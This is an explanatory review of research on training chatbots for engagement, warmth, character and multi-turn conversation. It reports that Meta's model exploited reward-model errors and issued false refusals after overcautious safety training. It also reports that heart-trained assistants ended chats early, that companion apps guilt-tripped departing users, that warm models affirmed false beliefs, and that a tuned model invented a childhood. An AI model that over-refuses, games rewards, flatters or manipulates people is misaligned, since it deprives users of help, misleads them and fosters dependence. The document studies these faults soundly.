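The model also became much better at staying in character. Instruction violations, which include using the wrong tone, losing a personality trait and refusing to discuss a suitable topic, fell from 26.6% of replies in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. A language model counted them in conversations where testers mildly tried to make the model break character.

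Replies stayed short, which suits small talk. They averaged 67.8 tokens in version 8 and 40.6, or about 30 words, in version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Roller and colleagues' judges had preferred longer replies from Blender, but those judges were not taking part in the conversations.

### When one measure improved and another got worse

In version 5, the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from 23.4% to 15.9%, but false refusals in testers' chats rose from 17.0% to 29.0%, and instruction violations rose from 17.9% to 22.2%. Meta blames the refusals on overcautious safety training. Refusals could rise while preachiness fell, possibly because a curt refusal contains no lecture.

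Later versions slowly corrected this. Version 6 cut instruction violations to 13.7% and false refusals to 23.6%, but preachy tone rose again to 18.6%. False refusals in testers' chats did not fall below version 4's level until version 10. They were far more common in users' chats at first, making up nearly half of the replies tested for version 9. That rate later fell, but it partly rose again in version 15. Meta's summary describes a fall from over 20% to under 5%, which doesn't match its figures for the individual versions.

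Version 12 failed in a different way. The reward model based on users' chats rated it much higher than the previous version, but the one based on testers' chats rated it lower, and people who used it wrote less. Meta concluded that training had exploited the first reward model's mistakes. It now treats a large gap between the two models' ratings as a warning and tries to keep win rates below 65%. The gap is the more convincing warning, since versions 11 and 14 both had win rates over 65% and were among the most successful.

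Version 13 brought engagement back, but long, unformatted blocks of text rose from 1.3% to 6.8% of replies. Version 14 cut them to 0.9%.

The history of emoji is less clear. Meta writes that their use more than tripled, peaked around versions 11 and 12, and fell after it changed the instructions to annotators. But it reports emoji in 27.8% of version 1's replies and 16.7% of version 12's, and gives no figures for later versions. The increase Meta quotes, 238.5%, exactly matches the rise in replies containing lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%, so Meta probably attached the number to the wrong measure. Version 12 could still have used more emoji in each reply that had any.

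A separate experiment shows how hard such habits are to remove. Meta deleted emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emoji couldn't directly raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward model may also have given higher scores to cheerful wording, which tends to come with emoji. Meta now cleans up the conversations it trains on as well as the replies. It also removed stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from the training text, which reduced repetitive phrases in live chats by 60%.

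### What earlier models learned from users' reactions

Meta had already tried learning from users' behavior. BlenderBot, a later version of Blender, went online in August 2022 and had sent the public 3.1 million messages by January 2023. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used these conversations to find out which messages had worked, without asking anyone to rate them.

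Meta trained a classifier to predict how a user would react to a message, such as whether they would reply with at least 20 words. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get that reaction. BlenderBot itself stayed the same. Paid online workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked 200 replies of each kind for bad behaviour. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

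| Reaction the classifier looked for | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing messages likely to get any reply made BlenderBot more controversial and no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking people into answering. Choosing messages likely to get a long reply produced the largest improvement but also more unfriendly messages, since angry users may also write at length. Unfriendly messages rose only from 18 to 25 out of 200, however, which could easily be chance. When the classifier selected for joy, controversial messages fell from 34 to 17 out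 of 200, which is less likely to be chance.

Most of the signals also made BlenderBot ask for information more often, probably because questions are an easy way to get an answer. When the target was a reply of at least five words, it did so in 56% of its messages, up from 32.5%.

A heart has the opposite effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant to earn the heart that users can add to a message. They combined three rewards:

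total reward = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + *w* × predicted chance of a heart

With *w* at 0.3, hearts rose by 28% in live tests, from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 messages. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions.

It also began saying goodbye too soon. People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the assistant, and a high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. With *w* at 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and the assistant did not say goodbye repeatedly.

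Meta says it kept thumbs-up predictions out of CharacterFlywheel's reinforcement learning partly because people tend to press the button at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. It compares the result to the sycophancy that appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI used similar feedback.

### Does engagement measure good conversation?

People who are bored by a chat can leave, so if they come back the next day, they probably got something out of it. Meta's results give this some support. Before the launch, annotators preferred the model's replies to GPT-4o's in 46.2% of comparisons for version 7, up from 37.4% for version 3. Small live tests of three early versions also showed gains, although some of these may have been due to chance. While Meta pursued engagement, the model also got better at staying in character and lectured less.

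But engagement can rise without any improvement in the conversation. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and Meta credits this feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth, that version's entire gain. Version 10 began sending pictures without being asked, which Meta calls the main reason for its increase.

Depth also depends heavily on the people who write most. Suppose that in a week 95 users send 10 messages each and 5 users send 400 each. If those five start sending 500 each and nobody else changes, depth rises by 17%, nearly as much as it did for version 11. Those five may be enjoying the conversations, or they may be unable to stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), signs of emotional dependence on chatbots tend to accompany heavy use.

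Flattery raises engagement too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the flattering version rated its replies about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

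Their experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being told off. It also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. Small talk seldom involves a moral judgment, but it offers many chances to flatter someone about their cooking or sense of humour.

The best evidence on dependence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Steering made some versions relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and others cold and formal.

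At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the lead had shrunk to 4 points by the 20th session. These versions also left people sadder about ending their conversations and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, with no measurable benefit to their mental health or social lives. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

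These results are a problem for a one-week test because, at the rate the lead shrank, it would still have been more than nine points after five sessions. Meta's live tests included people who had already used the characters for months, so novelty can't explain all of its gains, but a week is too short to show whether people will still enjoy a new style a month later. The trial also gives some reason for optimism about small talk, because people preferred moderate warmth to the most intense version. This suggests that a developer gains little by making a character effusive.

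A chatbot can also keep people talking without pleasing them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how popular companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 37% of cases the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something it had yet to tell them. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of anger and curiosity, not enjoyment. Every extra message would count towards depth, but breadth might eventually fall because people also said they were more likely to abandon the app.

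It is still uncertain whether heavy use harms people in the long term. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that those who used companions more intensively at the start tended to report lower wellbeing later, but only if they kept up the heavy use. The effects were tiny, and growing unhappiness may have led people to use their companions more.

### What Meta did not measure

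Meta published no measures of drift, sycophancy, self-disclaimers or users' wellbeing for its 15 versions of the model. The measure closest to sycophancy is the share of replies with positive sentiment, which rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, but that share would include both cheerful remarks about the weekend and empty praise.

The rate of instruction violations is Meta's closest measure of drift, because the testers held real conversations. But Meta gives only one rate per version, so a character that followed its instructions for ten turns and then broke them repeatedly could score the same as one that broke them occasionally throughout. The reinforcement learning also rewarded only the next reply in an existing conversation, not the whole conversation.

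The reward models also had trouble with long chats, giving them systematically lower scores whether or not the replies were worse. When Meta looked for difficult conversations by picking those with the lowest scores, role-play and romance turned up four times as often as they should have. Meta now picks conversations where the model's possible replies differ most in score.

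## Training for character, for warmth and for whole conversations

Meta trained its social model for engagement and scored its replies one at a time. Other groups have changed different parts of post-training. Anthropic trains Claude towards a written description of its character, and academic researchers have published a version of that method that anyone can run. Researchers at Oxford trained models to sound warmer, then checked whether the models' answers were still correct. Several groups have changed the reward to score each reply by how the conversation goes afterwards.

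### Anthropic's written character

Claude 3 was the first Claude model to go through what Anthropic calls character training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), researchers start with a list of traits written in the first person, such as being willing to disagree and not just telling people what they want to hear. Claude then writes messages a user might send that relate to a trait, such as questions about values. With the traits in its context, it writes several replies to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings. No human rates the replies, but researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour and adjust the list.

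Some of the traits concern being an AI. In one, Claude wants "a warm relationship" with people but also wants them to understand that it can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them. Anthropic had previously trained models to say that they weren't sentient or to avoid the subject. The only Claude 3 trait that dealt directly with sentience described it as a hard question about which much is still uncertain. This uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a flat statement about lasting feelings, but it means Claude has no reason to deny being sentient whenever somebody asks how it is.

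Anthropic made a similar argument about opinions. A model picks up leanings during training, so if its developer trains it to deny having any, it will seem more objective than it is. The same could apply to a disclaimer about favourite films.

Anthropic reports that many people found Claude 3 more engaging to talk to. It thinks character training may be part of the reason, but gives no measurements. It also says that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait in a model.

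A much longer text has since replaced the list of traits. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Anthropic published the full version, over 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude's character and concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. Claude also uses the constitution to write training data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

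The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants Claude to see itself neither as a science-fiction robot nor as a digital human, and to explore its existence "with curiosity and openness". This gives Claude more to say in small talk than a denial does. But it still can't talk about what it had for dinner, and a model that finds its own existence interesting may bring it up when the user wanted to talk about the rain. Two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked about little besides their own existence, and Anthropic released that model almost a year after describing character training.

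In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says that it trains Claude to chat conversationally and respond warmly, but that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way. On this view, character training mostly selects which human-like manner the assistant will have, rather than creating that manner.

### Open Character Training, step by step

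Anthropic has not published enough detail for others to repeat its method. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version and tested it on small Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models (four to eight billion parameters). They trained each model on 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a nonchalant, a loving and a deliberately harmful one.

They first wrote roughly ten statements for each character. The humorous character's statements include "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

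Preference training came next. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, served as a teacher. It received the statements in its system prompt and answered a set of messages in character. The small model answered the same messages in its ordinary manner. The researchers then trained the small model to favour the teacher's replies over its own, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO scores a reply by how much more likely training has made it:

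score(y) = β × log(new probability of y / original probability of y)

P(preferred reply wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of preferred − score of rejected))

The second line is the formula that reward models use. Training pushes this probability towards 1. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. With that value, if the model has become ten times as likely to write the preferred reply and a tenth as likely to write the rejected one, the scores are 0.23 and −0.23, and the probability is 0.61, still well below 1.

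The researchers also instructed the teacher not to comment on its own traits or give disclaimers, which they thought would be jarring. So whatever the character, training discouraged the disclaimer wherever the small model opened with "As an AI" and the teacher didn't. This didn't remove disclaimers entirely. In one reply about vaccines, the sarcastic Llama makes a joke of the disclaimer, offering to put on its surprised face and then saying it hasn't got one because it's "just a language model".

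In the last step, the partly trained model answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, including requests for a diary entry, an encyclopedia-style biography and a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained the model to imitate all 12,000 texts. They found the conversations much more varied than the answers to the prompts. In one, two sarcastic copies described watching paint dry in great detail. These conversations were a third as long as the ones in which Claude became mystical, so they probably stopped before any similar ending.

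### Does the character hold?

Maiya and colleagues tried to break each character by adding instructions to stop role-playing and answer as the model's real self. They trained a classifier to recognise the 11 characters from a reply. Models given a character only by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering the activations worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. Models trained to have a character kept it best on average. Unlike activation capping, which holds a model near its default persona, this training changes that default.

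Another test is closer to the problem of drift. The original, untrained model answered a question in its usual manner, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue, with a reply in the wrong style already in the context for it to copy. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of a character's replies the classifier found with how often it was right when it named that character; a perfect score is 1. The lower rows give the share of comparisons in which a language model judged the trained model's replies more coherent.

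| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character on the second turn, preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character on the second turn, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The texts that the models wrote about themselves evidently made them less likely to copy the earlier style. But the test had only one follow-up, and a companion has to stay in character through hundreds. The classifier may also reward obvious signs of a character, such as constant sarcasm, which people would tire of.

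The researchers also measured how strongly each model favoured some traits over others. They gave it two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had another model identify the choice. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving character, it was 0.87. Traits that conflicted with the character also became less common, although the written statements hadn't mentioned them. A short description can therefore give quite different models much the same manner and fill in some of what nostalgebraist called the void.

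Maiya and colleagues conclude that training left general abilities intact, except in the harmful character. But in their own results, Qwen did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with one meant to tell hard truths. Each score has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's score fell less, and Gemma's rose slightly.

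### Warmer models made more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) looked for this kind of drawback in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, making the style warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o itself.

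The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions that invite conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

The researchers then gave each question an extra sentence in which the user expressed a feeling or stated a wrong answer as their own belief ("I think the answer is London").

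| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for, or deference to, the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions, so those figures presumably come from the harder conditions. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Sad users therefore got the worst results, and people are also likely to mention sadness in a chat when they want a warm reply.

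Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the procedure on three of the models, using the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, and refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length still left an effect on errors of 7.0 points.

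The controls are good evidence that the warm style caused the errors, but the style included more than tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions the researchers gave GPT-4o. It had to write as the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate their feelings and offer reassurance. A model trained on thousands of such replies may learn to validate whatever the user says. When asked a trivia question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in 2000, one warm model began with "You're absolutely right", though the question as printed contains no claim. It then wrongly named John Swinney, who took over the job.

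A friend can also be warm by teasing or remembering a detail, and neither requires agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They don't establish whether either would work. Putting the same instructions in a system prompt, without training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

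Few people ask medical questions in small talk, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests overstate the risk if users rarely combine feelings with factual questions. But casual chat contains claims that people half believe, and users may not check them. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was wrong.

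### Training out the disclaimer

In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) trained models to avoid self-disclaimers. They had a large Llama model write questions, many of them small talk, such as "What's the best thing about your daily routine?" A smaller Llama then answered each question twice, once as a friend chatting and once in formal, impersonal language. Many of the formal replies to personal questions were disclaimers. Çalık and Akkus used DPO on 10,884 such pairs of replies to train three models to favour the casual one.

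They then showed people a reply from a trained model and one from the original, with emoji removed, and asked which seemed more human-like. They also ran six standard tests. The largest change was on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows exact instructions.

| Model | Trained version chosen | IFEval before | IFEval after | Change in average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.6% | 74.1 | 65.0 | −1.2 |
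| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5% | 75.9 | 72.8 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.6% | 63.8 | 54.5 | −0.7 |

Scores on the other five tests barely changed, so the averages hide a considerable loss in two of the models. The formal replies were also the orderly, precise ones, so training against them may have weakened the models' precision and formatting as well as their formality.

The 2,000 votes show that the training worked as intended, but they don't show that people would enjoy the chat more. Voters chose which reply seemed more human, and a reply that begins "I'm just an AI" is very unlikely to win that comparison. The voters were mostly secondary-school students who were not native English speakers, and they didn't hold conversations with the models.

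When asked for its favourite childhood memory, one trained model described a family holiday at the beach when it was about eight, with siblings, sandcastles and a rainstorm. The original model said it had no memories, then listed five kinds that people often cherish and asked for the user's own. Training had replaced the disclaimer with an invented life like Blender's, which is unsurprising because the instructions for the casual replies told the model that it was human and needn't mention being an AI. Çalık and Akkus recommend that human-like systems disclose that they are machines.

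Their data also contains a better answer. In the preferred reply to the question about a daily routine, the chatbot says it doesn't really have one, "since I'm just a chatbot and all", but that it loves how every conversation is different. The objection to OpenAI's "it means a lot" also applies to "love", but the reply is friendly, admits that the speaker is a chatbot and keeps to the subject. A developer could use the same method but keep pairs like this one and discard those with invented grandmothers and holidays.

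### Why the next reply is the wrong thing to score

In all of this training, the model learned from replies to a fixed message or conversation history. Ordinary RLHF works the same way, so a reply's score doesn't depend on what the user writes back.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A user writes that they have finally made soup after a long day. Reply A praises them lavishly, and the reward model gives it 0.9. Reply B, a short remark about the soup, scores 0.7. After Reply A, the user may just say thanks, which leaves so little to respond to that the assistant's next reply scores 0.3. After Reply B, they may say more about the soup or the day, and the next reply scores 0.8.

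| | Score now | Chance the user says more | Expected next score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lavish praise | 0.9 | 20% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40 | 1.30 |
| B: short remark | 0.7 | 90% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 | 1.45 |

Training on the next reply favours A by 0.2. Training on the total favours B by 0.15.

Even a total of the scores for each reply can mislead, because good replies don't always add up to a good conversation. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out that an assistant can draft a good introduction and a good conclusion and still leave the user with an article whose parts don't fit together. They therefore want to score the conversation as a whole.

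### Getting lost when the details come one at a time

The best-measured failure over several turns involves tasks. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one task, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user gives the number he makes in an hour, the number he needs and the rate at which they melt.

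Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages. When they received all the pieces in one message, they kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction accounts for little of the loss. The researchers ran every instruction ten times. The models' good runs became only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

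The study traces the failure to several behaviors. The models offered a full solution too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and then relied on their own wrong answers. Long replies made this worse because they contained more guesses. The two reasoning models wrote replies that were a third longer and did no better.

Reminders helped somewhat, as they did with drifting personas. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

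| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Small talk has no hidden instruction to piece together, but the model still seems to guess early at what the user wants. When Ramnauth and colleagues' volunteer mentioned a hiking trip, the model treated the remark as a finished request. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models can do multi-turn tasks but fail mainly because they misread what the user wants. If so, the same fault could lead them to treat a remark as a request for advice.

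Newer training has removed most of the loss in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) give one copy of a model the whole task in a single message and another copy the same task spread over several turns, then train the second copy to match the first's behaviour. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The method requires a complete version of the task to learn from, which a friendly chat doesn't have because a user's remarks about soup and rain don't add up to an instruction.

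### Rewards from simulated futures

CollabLLM needs no complete version. During training, the model writes a reply, and the software then plays the conversation forward several times with a second language model as the user. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward for a reply = average of R(conversation so far + simulated continuation)

R = task success − length penalty + engagement rating

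The length penalty grows with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues tried looking one, two or three turns ahead. Looking further ahead generally gave better results, and all three did better than scoring only the immediate reply.

They trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters and compared it with the same model given a prompt encouraging it to ask clarifying questions. The simulated users wanted help with a document, some code or a mathematics problem. "Success" below means similarity to a target document, the share of code that passed its tests, or the share of correct answers.

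| Task | Success, prompt only | Success, CollabLLM | Interactivity, prompt only | Interactivity, CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62 | 92 |
| Code | 11.0 | 13.0 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics | 12.5 | 16.5 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task success, which amounts to between two and four points. Interactivity rose far more, but a language model rated it and training had rewarded a similar rating, so part of that gain may only show that the model learned to produce responses that such a judge rates highly.

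The evidence from people is better. In a trial with 201 paid online workers who wrote documents with an assistant's help, CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut their writing time by 10.4%.

In small talk, R would lose its first term, leaving only the length penalty and the engagement rating. The penalty would help, since assistants write far too much in casual conversation. Everything besides length would depend on the rating, and a judge that looks for interactivity may score questions highly, which would reward the interviewing habit that Blender already had. If a developer replaced the rating with the number of messages users send, training would reward the model for making it difficult to leave, as some companion apps do.

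### The users in the simulation

This method depends on how the simulated user responds. In the soup example, a real person went on talking 20% of the time after lavish praise. A language model trained to be agreeable might go on 70% of the time. The expected next score after reply A would then be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, raising its total to 1.55. Reply B still totals 1.45, so training on the whole conversation would favour the lavish praise, just as training on single replies does.

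In earlier experiments, some simulated users echoed their partner and others failed to stop once they had what they needed. Such faults distort the measurement in a test, but they do more damage in training because the model changes its behaviour to suit them.

Wu and colleagues instructed the simulator to match the user's earlier style and behave as people typically do. It also had a hidden goal, which someone making small talk doesn't have. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of their own simulated conversations to see whether the simulator passed on the right information and whether the software scored the replies properly, and found errors in fewer than 5%. They say the conversations don't represent how people talk to assistants, and think real ones would go worse, since their simulated users always supplied every detail in the end and rarely did anything unexpected.

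One remedy is to train the simulator too. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave a language model a persona and rewarded it after every message for staying consistent. A second model scored each message from 0 to 1 by checking it against the persona's description, earlier messages or answers to questions about the persona. The resulting simulated users contradicted themselves significantly less than ones that were only prompted or were trained on example conversations.

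Consistency is only part of sounding like a person. A simulated nurse who brings up nursing in every message would score well on consistency but sound unnatural. Real people forget things, change their minds and lose interest. Rewarding consistency doesn't train a simulator to do any of this, and may train it not to.

Replacing the simulator with people is hard because the method needs several continuations from the same point. For every reply the model tries out, a different person would have to pick up the same half-finished chat each time, which Wu and colleagues rule out as too costly. They used people only in the final trial, on document writing. Those participants had a document to finish, which gave them a reason to answer the assistant's questions that someone making small talk doesn't have.
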